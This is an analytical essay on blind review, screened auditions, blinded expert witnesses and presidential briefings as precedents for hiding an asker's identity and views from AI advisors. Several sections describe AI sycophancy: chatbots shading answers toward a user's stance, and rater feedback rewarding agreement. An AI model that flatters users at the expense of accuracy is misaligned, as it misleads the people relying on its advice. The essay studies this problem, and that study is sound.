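# Blind Review and Anonymous Intermediaries as Precedents for AI Advice

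## Who is hidden from whom

Blinding means withholding a piece of information, usually someone's identity, from a person or system that has to judge or advise. Many scientific journals withhold authors' names from reviewers. Orchestras put a screen between auditioning musicians and the jury. A lawyer can hire an expert witness through a go-between, so that the expert writes an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. A question can likewise reach an AI model without the name of the person who wants the answer. Most of the strong evidence on blinding concerns judges who do not know whose work they are judging, and researchers have learned less about advisors who do not know whom they are advising.

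In December 2025, while Elon Musk was visiting the Oval Office, Donald Trump spent hours questioning Musk's chatbot, Grok. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME magazine's account, in which Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. According to an official who was present, Grok called Maduro a repressive dictator whom most of the country disliked, and predicted that many people there would welcome the fall of the regime. The next month US forces seized Maduro, and celebrations did break out. No evidence shows that the chatbot determined the operation, according to AFP's report in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The prediction came true, but it was also what a president considering such a mission would like to hear. One exchange cannot show whether the asker's position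 influenced the answer. Testing that would require asking the same question in another person's name and comparing the answers.

The president's question could reach a chatbot by two routes. On the direct route, the message gives the president's name and office, says that the president expects Venezuelans to welcome Maduro's capture, and asks whether that is right. On the other route, an aide or a piece of software receives this message, removes the name, the office and the opinion, and asks the chatbot how the population of Venezuela would probably react if foreign forces captured the country's president. The asker is the person who wants the advice, and the advisor is the person or AI model that answers. An intermediary, such as the aide or the software, is a person, office or program that passes questions and answers between them and can remove identifying details on the way.

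The second route defends against two faults, status bias and sycophancy. Status bias means judging the same content differently depending on the rank or fame of the person concerned. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The two overlap, but either can occur alone. A model shows status bias if it calls a plan sound when a president proposes it and reckless when a student does. It is sycophantic if it calls the student's plan sound because the student seems fond of it, regardless of rank.

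Hiding who is asking can also serve secrecy. When senior Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House in October 2026 to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots, they also asked about security safeguards and third parties' access to the material. An intermediary might hide a leader's interests from the company that runs the model without improving the answers.

### Four human arrangements

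Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, a philosophical defence of blind review, define blinding more narrowly, as the removal of "task-irrelevant" information. They count information as task-relevant when it is good evidence for answering the question the task poses. The same fact can therefore be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another, or become relevant at a later stage of the same review. They list name, affiliation, gender, race, age, socioeconomic status and professional track record among the facts about authors that journals might mask.

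In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author does not learn who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows the other. The editor sends out the manuscript without its authors' names, collects the reports and sees both identities throughout. The editor therefore holds the key, the record that links an anonymous item to a person. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), the American standard for these terms, also defines a triple version in which the deciding editor does not see the names either. NISO uses "anonymized" because some readers find "blind" ableist, but the older terms remain common. The philosophy journal *Ergo* uses triple-blind review, and Ballantyne and Celniker quote its request that reviewers who recognise an author decline without saying why, since the explanation might reveal the author to the editor. Names hidden during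 review may become visible when the article is published.

*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes how major American orchestras also hide candidates from the jury during auditions. Candidates play short excerpts, chosen beforehand by the orchestra, behind a heavy cloth or something like a large room divider. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps that could reveal a candidate's sex. Where there is no carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself. Jurors rate candidates by number, and only the personnel manager can match numbers to names. The jury learns the names after the last blind round. At the time of the study, finals were rarely blind, and the music director almost always took part in them.

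Some orchestras have since extended their use of the screen. Whitley (2023), in *Symphony Notes*, describes auditions at the Nashville Symphony, which keeps the screen up in every round. The committee sits behind it, out in the hall, so that the cloth does not muffle the player's sound. Candidates may not speak to the committee, so a proctor on the stage takes their questions. Whitley, the union steward, checks the screen for gaps before each round.

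A blinded expert witness writes a report without knowing who the client is. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide that promotes the method to litigators, the lawyer specifies the qualifications and supplies a file of facts, and an intermediary finds an expert who is willing to testify for either side. If the lawyer decides to use the opinion, the expert learns the client's identity, but by then the core of the opinion is already in writing. This is a form of two-stage reveal, in which someone records a judgment blind and makes any later change openly.

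The staff who stand between a president and the intelligence agencies seem at first to be the closest match to an intermediary between a leader and an AI model. The President's Daily Brief is a classified digest that the agencies prepare for the president. *First Callers*, a study for the CIA (Treverton 2013), describes the routine of the mid-1990s. Staff met early in the morning to plan the next day's edition, offices around the agency drafted items until evening, and editing continued overnight. Between about six and nine in the morning, briefers carried the document by hand to its readers, took questions, and went back to the agency for answers they could not give on the spot. Under George H. W. Bush, the CIA sent its replies to the president's follow-up questions through the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft.

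Go-betweens carried information in both directions, but nobody hid the president from the writers of the President's Daily Brief. When the briefers returned to headquarters, colleagues asked them whether the readers had raised questions or wanted more on any issue, and the answers fed into the next edition. A CIA article describes the brief as, among other things, a way for presidents to give feedback and set tasks. Beth Sanner, who ran the brief for two years and later briefed the president in person, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the agencies prepare it with the president in mind: "It's his book." An intermediary blinds an advisor only by removing information, and the briefers are there partly to bring the readers' reactions back to the writers.

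The routine hid the authors, if it hid anyone, because a briefer spoke for the many offices that contributed to each edition. In George W. Bush's second term, the White House added "deep dives", in which the president heard from the expert analyst on the subject. Several participants found these conversations more useful than the document.

| Arrangement | Who is hidden | From whom | Who holds the key | Revealed later? |
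|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind review | Author and reviewer | Each other | Editor | Author at publication; reviewer only if the journal prints reviewers' names |
| Screened audition | Musician | Jury | Personnel manager | After the last blind round |
| Blinded expert witness | Client | Expert | Intermediary | Only if the lawyer uses the opinion |
| President's Daily Brief | No one by rule | – | – | – |
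| Blinded route to an AI advisor | Asker | AI model | Intermediary | A matter of design |

### Hiding the author and hiding the asker

Blind review hides the person who made a piece of work from the reviewer or juror who assesses it. A judge who knows the name might favour prominent people or mark down unknown ones. Ballantyne and Celniker point out that friendship and rivalry can have the same effect. Without the name, the judge has much less to go on besides the work.

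In advice, the hidden person is the one who will receive it, and hiding them is meant to keep the advisor from trying to please them. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), calls a courtroom expert who knows the client "malleable", because the client can shape the opinion. The blinded expert therefore belongs with the AI advisor, whereas peer review and auditions use a similar screen to hide the person being judged.

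The difference matters because reviewers who favor famous authors and advisors who flatter presidents may have different reasons. A reviewer may reason, rightly or wrongly, that good authors write good papers, so an author's fame is a clue to the paper's quality. An advisor who tells a president what the president hopes to hear usually can't reason this way, because a president's fame is not evidence about the mood in Caracas. However, a president's belief about Venezuela may rest on secret reports, so an advisor could reasonably give it some weight. A trial in which hiding authors' names changed reviewers' scores would therefore be weak evidence that hiding users' names changes an AI model's advice, because it would not test how advisors respond to the people they serve.

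Anyone who asks an advisor for an opinion on their own plan is both author and asker, so the advisor may be both overawed and eager to please. Different people can also hold these roles. In November 2026 Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed Welsh Labour in Cardiff. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, the government did not say who had written the draft, and said that it did not use the suggestions. The aide was the asker, Burnham was the speaker, and the author may have been a third person. Leaving out the aide's name would have hidden little from ChatGPT if the text made clear whose speech it was.

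Hiding someone's identity also has different drawbacks in peer review and in advice. Readers expect a scientific paper to stand on its own, whoever wrote it, but advice often has to fit the person who receives it. Whether Venezuelans would celebrate has the same answer for everyone who asks, but what to do about it depends on what the asker has the power to do. A model that knows nothing about the asker must guess or answer in general terms.

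### Identity, rank and stated view

The president's direct message contained three things that an intermediary could remove, and removing one does not remove the others. Identity is who is asking. Rank is that person's position, which a message can reveal without a name, as in "a head of government is asking." A stated view is any opinion the asker reveals.

Knowing who someone is tends to reveal their rank and opinions too. A model trained on years of news coverage can infer a sitting president's office and many of their opinions from the name alone. But people can reveal an opinion without giving a name or rank. A student who writes "I am fairly sure this proof is correct" shows the model which answer would be welcome, and that can be enough to produce sycophancy.

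The human arrangements hide different parts of this bundle. An audition screen hides identity during judging, but rank may already have affected who was invited or which round they entered. Whitley notes that some orchestras choose whom to invite by looking at résumés, which Nashville has stopped doing, and Goldin and Rouse describe musicians who went straight to a semifinal or final because they already played in a comparable orchestra. A journal that strips names and affiliations from a manuscript hides the author's identity and much of their rank, but it cannot hide the author's view, because reviewers have to assess it. For an expert witness, the client's fame may not matter at all, but the client's side does, because it reveals which conclusion the client wants. A blinded expert therefore comes closest to an advisor who has not heard the asker's opinion.

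Hiding a leader's name, rank and opinion from an AI advisor takes three different kinds of editing. Software can delete a name. Rank is harder to remove because it shows in the details. For example, "if I order the raid" reveals that the writer commands an army. Even a single word can reveal an opinion, since "how happy would Venezuelans be?" assumes an answer that "how would Venezuelans react?" leaves open. To remove the opinion, the intermediary has to reword the question, which also gives it the power to change what the leader is asking.

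## Theory of when hiding identity helps and when it hurts

Removing a leader's opinion from a question is worthwhile only if knowing that opinion would make an advisor's answer worse. Economists have modelled why an employee who knows the boss's opinion might give worse advice, and what evaluators lose when they don't know whose work they are judging. Almost all of these economic models concern people who work for a reward, and an AI model may or may not share their incentives.

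### The yes-man model

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives the standard account. A firm wants its workers to find things out, which takes effort. When the firm cannot measure the result objectively, a supervisor has to judge the work subjectively, which gives workers a reason to match their reports to the supervisor's opinion.

*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simplified version. A boss wants to know a number X, such as the percentage of a population that would welcome a foreign raid, and has a rough estimate, B. An employee can produce a separate estimate, S, which has less error the harder the employee works. Because nobody will ever learn X, the boss cannot pay the employee for getting close to it, and pays for closeness to B instead.

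Suppose the employee knows nothing about B except that it is an honest attempt at X. The employee's best guess at B is then S, so reporting S truthfully also pays best. If the errors in S and B are independent, the average squared gap between S and B equals v_S + v_B, where v_S and v_B are the variances (average squared errors) of the two errors. Harder work shrinks v_S, which brings the report closer to B as well as to X, so effort is rewarded too.

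Now let the employee pick up a hint about the boss's opinion, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. Call the hint G, and let v_G be the variance of its error as a guide to B. The employee has two clues to B, and the report that pays best is a weighted average of them:

report = w × S + (1 − w) × G, where w = v_G / (v_G + v_S + v_B)

If the three variances are equal, w is one third, so the employee's own evidence makes up only a third of the report. As the hint becomes exact, w falls to zero. The employee then repeats the boss's opinion and has no reason to do any research. The employee earns a reward for finding out what the boss thinks, but this adds nothing to what the boss knows about X.

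Hiding the opinion reverses this. The vaguer the hint, the closer w comes to one, because people cannot shift toward a belief they cannot guess. Hanson concludes that the boss in this model should hide the estimate for as long as possible. Prendergast instead considers having the firm give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though incentive pay is what makes them work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. In theory, then, blinding is one of several remedies, though it may be the easiest to apply when nobody can write such a contract.

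The model also depends on nobody checking the answer. Nyman and Cummins find in *Yes-Men in Tournaments* that employees competing for promotion become yes men when their supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. An advisor's forecast of next month's inflation can soon be checked against a published figure, but advice to a president about how people would react to a raid may never be checked, because the raid may not happen.

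An employee who cannot see one person's opinion can still guess what people in general believe. *Peer prediction* schemes reward people for agreeing with one another when nobody can verify the answer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) examines what happens when participants can choose between an informative signal that takes effort to get and an easy one that everybody sees. Students grading each other's essays, for example, could read them carefully or just go by length. If they all go by length, they agree and collect the reward. An advisor who does not know the leader's view could similarly play safe by repeating conventional opinion.

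*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) tested in the laboratory whether workers agree with a manager to win favor. Participants first gave their opinions on four topics of artistic taste and public policy. Three workers then performed a task, and a manager chose which of them received the high payoff. In one version, the workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's, and most of them did. In another version, chance assigned the payoffs, so agreement earned nothing. Some workers still moved toward the manager's opinions, but the comparison showed that most of the conformity was strategic. Workers who had done badly at the task conformed more, and many managers did reward agreement. Paying managers according to the workers' output made them give more weight to performance, but they still preferred people who agreed with them. Because the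 opinions concerned taste and policy, the experiment cannot measure how much accuracy people lose by conforming to whoever pays them.

Hanson was puzzled that real bosses often announce their opinions, because in the model they should keep quiet. One of his explanations is that bosses want to display dominance. Another is that their own bosses may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Leaders who can hide their opinions may therefore choose not to.

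### Conformity without a reward for agreement

Advisors can lean toward a leader's view even when nobody pays them to agree. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an advisor knows more than the decision maker about several projects and wants the same things, except that the advisor ignores the value of doing none of them. For example, an official may want a minister to fund one of two dams, while the minister may prefer to keep the money. The official may recommend the dam that will look more convincing, even when both of them would be better off with the other dam. Hiding the minister's name or opinion would not remove this temptation, because the official can still see which dam looks better.

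Chung and Harbaugh find that even an expert known to be unbiased panders by shifting toward an action the decision maker already favours, and the decision maker partly discounts the recommendation as a result. Blinding would help, since an expert who does not know which action the decision maker favours cannot pander to that preference.

In *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022), paying an advisor to do research gives the advisor a reason to misreport the strength of the findings, overstating them for expensive projects and understating them for cheap ones. An advisor who knows the project's cost therefore knows which way to shade the report, whoever is asking.

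Conformity can be reasonable. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* points out that an instruction contains information, so a sensible subordinate may follow it even when their own evidence points the other way. The paper also explains the opposite type, the no-man, who defies an instruction in order to look talented. Hiding the boss's view prevents both behaviors, but it also keeps subordinates from learning from that view.

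### Identity as evidence

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging an individual partly by the average record of similar people, because the individual's own quality is hard to see. The same reasoning applies to a person's own past record. Suppose a reviewer would score a paper at 60 on its contents alone, and the author's earlier papers averaged 80. If the reviewer's reading and the author's record are equally precise guides to the paper's quality, the best estimate is 70. If the reading is nine times as precise, the best estimate is 62, so knowing the name changes the score by only 2 points. Hiding the name therefore reduces accuracy most when the work is hardest to judge.

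Considering an author's record improves a reviewer's score only if the record is a fair guide to the new paper's quality. Uchida, an economist who studies blind evaluation, distinguishes accurate statistical discrimination, based on true beliefs about a group, from inaccurate discrimination, based on false ones. A reviewer who wrongly believes that an author's earlier papers were good makes the score less accurate by taking them into account.

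Ballantyne and Celniker consider the hardest case for their defence of blind review. Suppose 95% of an author's past papers are good, and a reviewer can tell good papers from bad less reliably than that. The reviewer would do better to trust the author's record. They accept the arithmetic but doubt that anyone can use it, because a published record leaves out the papers that journals rejected, a researcher's standards can slip after promotion, and a new project may use different methods and different colleagues. Since reviewers cannot tell when a record is reliable, Ballantyne and Celniker treat it as irrelevant to the task. This reply is strong for scientific papers but weaker where somebody keeps a complete record, as with forecasters whose predictions are all eventually checked.

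Revealing identity also affects how hard people work. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an evaluator who sees an imperfect sign of a project's quality and decides in advance whether to see the ability of the person who made it. Because the evaluator cannot commit to a standard beforehand, one who sees ability ends up too lenient with able people and too strict with less able ones. Both groups then have less reason to work hard, since able people can succeed with less effort and less able people have less hope of succeeding at all. Blind review holds everybody to the same standard, which often gives better incentives but discards information that would help the evaluator pick good projects.

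In the model, the evaluator prefers blind review when most applicants are able, acceptance is worth a lot to them, or the signal of quality is precise. The evaluator does better by seeing applicants' ability when most are weak, they gain little from acceptance, or the signal is vague. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) adds prejudice to a model of auditions. Above a certain level of bias against a group, even the biased evaluator prefers to audition applicants behind a screen, because it gives highly able applicants a strong reason to work. In practice, names may add less information than the theory allows. In the trial described in CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), blind scores predicted later citations and publication as well as scores from reviewers who saw the names did.

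These models describe people who judge others' work. When someone asks for advice, their identity matters mainly as a clue to how much their opinion is worth. Hiding a leader's opinion from an advisor loses less information than hiding an author's identity from a reviewer, because the leader still has the opinion and can combine it with the advice later. The reviewer can't take the author's identity into account later unless the editor reveals it.

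### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose two people estimate the same number and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake gives no clue to the other's. The best weighted average gives each estimate a weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error:

best estimate = (p₁ × x₁ + p₂ × x₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimates, and p₁ and p₂ are their precisions. If the advisor's evidence suggests that 40% of the population would welcome the raid, the leader's suggests 60%, and both are equally precise, the best joint estimate is 50%.

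Suppose a leader's estimate is 60 and an advisor's own estimate is 40. An advisor who does not know the leader's view reports 40, and the leader averages the two and arrives at 50. An honest advisor who does know it reports the best joint estimate, 50. If the leader treats this report as independent evidence and averages again, the result is 55, because the leader's opinion has been counted twice. A flatterer might ignore the leader's view as evidence but move 30% of the way toward it to win favour. That advisor reports 46, and the leader arrives at 53 after averaging.

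| Advisor | Report | Leader's final estimate | Share of the leader's own view in it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the leader's view | 40 | 50 | 50% | 7.1 points |
| Knows it and is honest | 50 | 55 | 75% | 7.9 points |
| Knows it and flatters | 46 | 53 | 65% | 7.4 points |

The typical errors (standard deviations) are based on a leader and an advisor who would each typically be off by 10 points on their own. Double counting loses part of the benefit of advice, but in this example even the flatterer's advice is better than none. The honest advisor does more damage than this mild flatterer, but a bolder flatterer who reported 58 would do even more, leaving the leader at 59.

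Blinding therefore prevents double counting even when nobody flatters. The leader could also prevent it by asking the honest advisor whether the 50 already includes the leader's 60 and, if it does, keeping 50 as the final estimate. A leader who knew that the flatterer always moves 30% of the way toward the leader's estimate could work back from 46 to 40. The problem arises when the leader does not know how much their own estimate influenced the report. If the advisor is blinded, the leader knows that it had no influence.

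*Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering as support for a claim that shifts toward the user's apparent stance by more than the user's new evidence justifies. The honest advisor is therefore not pandering if the leader gives good evidence for the 60. If the leader offers only a hunch, a shift to 50 looks like pandering. The size of the shift can't distinguish the two cases, since here the honest advisor moved further than the flatterer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how the error can reinforce itself when an AI model fits its answers to a user's belief, and the user mistakes those answers for new evidence and becomes more certain of that belief.

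Blinding can also hurt, depending on how much weight the leader gives to their own view. A leader who simply adopts the advice ends up at 40 with a blinded advisor and at 50, the right answer, with an honest one who knows the leader's view. Now let w be the weight the leader gives to their own 60. The final estimate is 40 + 20w after blinded advice and 50 + 10w after honest, informed advice. Blinding brings the leader closer to 50 only when w is more than one third. A busy official who will simply follow the advice therefore does better to tell an honest advisor everything, while a leader with firm opinions gains from hiding them.

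The example also assumes that everything the leader knows fits into one number. Suppose the leader has secretly learned that the country's army will not resist. An advisor who knew this might read the evidence about public opinion differently, and averaging afterwards cannot make up for leaving it out. Finally, the two errors may not be independent. If a leader's view comes from the same news coverage that an AI model was trained on, hiding the view does not remove the mistakes they share.

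### What theory cannot settle

The models predict the direction of these effects, but their size depends on how precise each side's information is and how far a given advisor slants its advice to please the user. Even an advisor that flatters may do some good. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 decision tasks, yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, possibly because a flattering reply can still contain facts and counterarguments that the user had overlooked.

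It is also unclear whether training gives AI models an incentive like the one Prendergast described. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, which puts the rater in the position of the boss. A rater who cannot check an answer may prefer the one that matches what they already believe. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formalises this with a system that chooses between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and receives feedback that rewards agreement. The system represents people's preferences on a single scale from honesty to agreement, so it cannot learn that people might value both. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic models more. If companies train on these people's approval, models could become more sycophantic.

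After training, a chatbot differs from an employee who conforms to a particular boss in the hope of a reward, because it gains nothing from pleasing a president. Its tendency to agree was formed earlier, by feedback from many people. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts this tendency with the deliberate flattery of human subordinates, who know their place in a hierarchy. Hiding the president's opinion removes the cue that triggers the tendency, but the model may still lean toward what a typical rater would have liked to hear. If most raters were ordinary people, their ratings would have done little to make the model agree more with a president than with a student. This reasoning supports hiding a leader's opinion from an AI model more strongly than hiding the leader's rank.

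## Randomised trials of hidden authorship in peer review

In theory, knowing an author's name could make a reviewer's score more or less accurate. Editors can measure the effect of names by hiding them from randomly chosen reviewers and comparing those reports with the others. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) collects 52 experiments that researchers ran inside working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. About 18 of them concern blinding, compared with roughly six for each of the other ideas, such as paying or training reviewers. Hiding a name is easy and leaves the rest of the review process unchanged.

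The trials bear on whether seeing a name changes reviewers' judgments, whether hiding it narrows the gap between high-status and low-status authors, and whether blind judgments are more accurate. A trial can answer the first question without answering the other two. If hiding names lowered every score by one point, names would clearly matter, but the gap between famous and unknown authors would stay the same, and nobody could tell whether the higher or the lower scores were right.

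### One manuscript, three author lines

Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics, wrote a paper on speculation in asset markets with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same Chapman University institute. In December 2021, Google Scholar listed about 54,000 citations for Smith and 42 for Inoua. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. The editor would normally have invited two to four reviewers, but invited 3,299 for an experiment that *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes.

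Each reviewer saw Smith named as corresponding author, Inoua named as corresponding author, or no name at all. Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, so naming either one was accurate, and some journals routinely show reviewers only the corresponding author. They had not posted the paper online or presented it anywhere, so reviewers could not identify them by searching for the title. The researchers randomly assigned whole institutions to the groups so that colleagues would not discover that their copies differed.

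An author's name can affect both who agrees to review a paper and what they write. To separate these effects, the researchers left the name out of the invitations to three of the five groups, so those reviewers learned it only from the manuscript, if at all. The other two groups saw the name in both the invitation and the manuscript, as reviewers usually do in single-blind review.

| Name in the invitation | Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or acceptance |
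|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 51.8% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 18.7% | 29.9% | 51.4% |

The first three rows give the cleanest comparison. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were about six times as likely as those who saw Inoua's to favour acceptance or a minor revision of the same text. Rejection matters most to an author, because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it sends back for revision after the first round. Compared with the nameless version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Smith's name also improved reviewers' answers to all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures were appropriate.

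In ordinary single-blind review, Inoua would have suffered less than the first row suggests. Among people who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who learned the name later. They rejected the paper 51.8% of the time, not significantly different from the 48.2% for the nameless version. Smith's advantage did not shrink in the same way. Someone deciding whether to hide names could therefore expect hiding them to hurt famous authors a lot and help unknown ones only a little.

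Huber and colleagues used one paper in one field, and they list other limits. Reviewers knew that they were taking part in a study of peer review, though not what it compared. Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial prejudice may have added to the effect of fame. The size of the effect may also depend on the paper. When no author was named, nearly half of the reviewers wanted to reject the paper and nearly a quarter wanted to accept it or ask for minor changes. This split suggests that the paper was hard to judge, and names should have the most influence on such papers.

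Reviewers could not have been trying to win Smith's favour, because the authors never learned who had reviewed them. Huber and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work assumed the new paper was good too, which psychologists call a halo effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of status bias in people who judge work, but it cannot show how an advisor treats a famous person who asks for advice and will read the answer.

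Earlier experiments with weaker designs had suggested the same effect. In 1982 Peters and Ceci took twelve articles that psychology journals had already published, gave them invented authors and obscure institutions, and submitted them again to the same journals. Editors or reviewers spotted three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine. Huber and colleagues point out that this could have happened even if names made no difference, because a process that accepted papers at random would also reject many of them the second time. In 2016 Okike and colleagues sent 256 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal a made-up study, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were more favourable. The trial did not include an unknown author, so it could not show whether reviewers were responding to the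 authors' prestige or to seeing any name at all.

### Whether blinding narrows status gaps

Most authors fall somewhere between a newcomer and a laureate, so researchers have to study ordinary submissions to learn how hiding names affects them.

The economist Rebecca Blank tested hidden authorship at the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, and published the results in 1991. The journal sent out about 1,500 submissions, the odd-numbered ones without their authors' names and the even-numbered ones with them. It accepted 10.6% of the blind submissions and 14.1% of the others. If each half held about 750 papers, chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in a hundred, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming.

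In Boudreau's account, blinding made little difference to authors at the top five economics departments, or to those at small colleges and low-ranked universities. The largest drops were among authors at departments ranked 6 to 50, at foreign institutions, and at American employers outside universities, such as the Federal Reserve. If names simply helped prestigious authors, those at the top five should have lost the most, but referees may have recognised the best-known authors anyway. The pattern may also be due to chance, since most of the estimates for particular groups were imprecise.

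In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) gave every paper to both blind and sighted reviewers, whereas Blank's design compares different papers with each other. WSDM is a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of its 500 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not, though 47 received only three reviews. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' verdicts as a measure of each paper's quality, then looked for kinds of paper that sighted reviewers favoured more than this measure would predict.

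When reviewers could see who had written a paper, three kinds of author raised its odds of a favourable review. A famous author, meaning one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and a hundred publications in total, multiplied the odds by 1.63. An author from one of the top 50 computer science universities multiplied them by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. In the study's model, a paper of average quality with none of these kinds of author had about a 14% chance of a favourable review when its authors were visible. A famous author raised that chance to about 21%, and an author from one of the four companies raised it to about 25%.

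Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this kind of test can report bias where none exists. Suppose that famous authors write better papers, by 10 points on average, and that no reviewer is biased. If blind scores measured quality perfectly, adjusting for them would remove the whole 10 points. If about half of the variation in blind scores is noise, the adjustment removes only about 5, and the other 5 are wrongly attributed to the famous name. At WSDM, two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the average of the two was roughly half noise. In simulations where reviewers agreed more closely than that, the test raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5% of the time. Under some plausible conditions it did so at least half the time.

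The conference also let reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, which added another difficulty. Reviewers who could see names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and leaned toward those from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in their interests as well as in whether they could see names. Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to show that there was no bias, and the WSDM results are compatible with a real one. Sighted reviewers at WSDM probably favoured famous authors, though the published multipliers may overstate how much.

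After the reviews were in, WSDM showed all reviewers the authors' names for the discussion stage, so the blind half of the experiment was roughly a two-stage reveal. Blind reviewers changed 41 of their roughly one thousand scores and sighted reviewers changed 32, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind reviewers' changes were also no larger. Learning the authors' names apparently did little to change scores that reviewers had already given.

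INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) announced another trial comparing blind and sighted reviewers, by Timothy Pleskac and colleagues. It covered 530 short abstracts submitted to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. At least three blind and three sighted reviewers rated each abstract on a nine-point scale. When reviewers saw the names, each step up in the coauthors' average academic rank added about 0.19 standard deviations to the score, but this advantage largely vanished when the names were hidden. Sighted reviewers also gave Asian first authors scores about 0.17 standard deviations lower than White first authors. They favoured first authors who were doctoral students, however, so visible names did not help senior people in every author position.

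The trial at *Functional Ecology* was larger. Its leader, Charles Fox, wrote in a post for LSE (2023) that single-blind review remains standard in most disciplines partly by tradition and partly because many people doubt that the benefits of double-blind review outweigh its drawbacks. In *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, Fox, Meyer and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier randomised trials at journals were few and mostly small. For about three years from 2019, they randomly assigned all 3,739 new research papers to single-blind or double-blind review, and 1,432 of these papers went to reviewers. All authors had to submit a version without names, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to half of them.

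The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* reports that reviewers who saw the names favoured first authors from richer countries and from countries where people speak English well, while blind reviewers treated all these groups much alike. The society publishes the journal and had promised in advance to be led by the results. The trial is the best evidence that blinding can narrow a gap on real submissions, although the gap it measured has more to do with authors' countries than with their fame.

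At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, Black scientists won grants far less often than White scientists. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 applications that the agency had already reviewed: 400 by Black scientists, 400 by White scientists with matching earlier scores and careers, and 400 chosen at random from those by White scientists. Staff removed names and institutions from a copy of each. New reviewers scored the applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). For each application, three reviewers saw the original and three saw the redacted copy, and 7,155 reviews came back.

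| Applicants | Average score, names visible | Average score, names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction cut the gap between the Black and the matched White applicants roughly in half, from about 0.23 points to 0.12. The gap narrowed because the White applicants' scores got worse, while the Black applicants' scores hardly changed. But in a prespecified test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The comparison with the random White group did pass a similar test. Nakamura and colleagues argue that the same pattern appearing in both comparisons matters more than which one reached statistical significance. This is reasonable, though the two comparisons share the same Black applications and so are not independent trials.

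Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, a commentary on the trial, objects that the reviewers never met as a panel, as NIH reviewers do before they vote on final scores. The matched White applications also scored better the second time than the Black ones, although the researchers had matched the two groups on their earlier scores. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean. White applications scored better on average, so those matched to weak scores had often been unlucky in their first review and tended to score better in the second.

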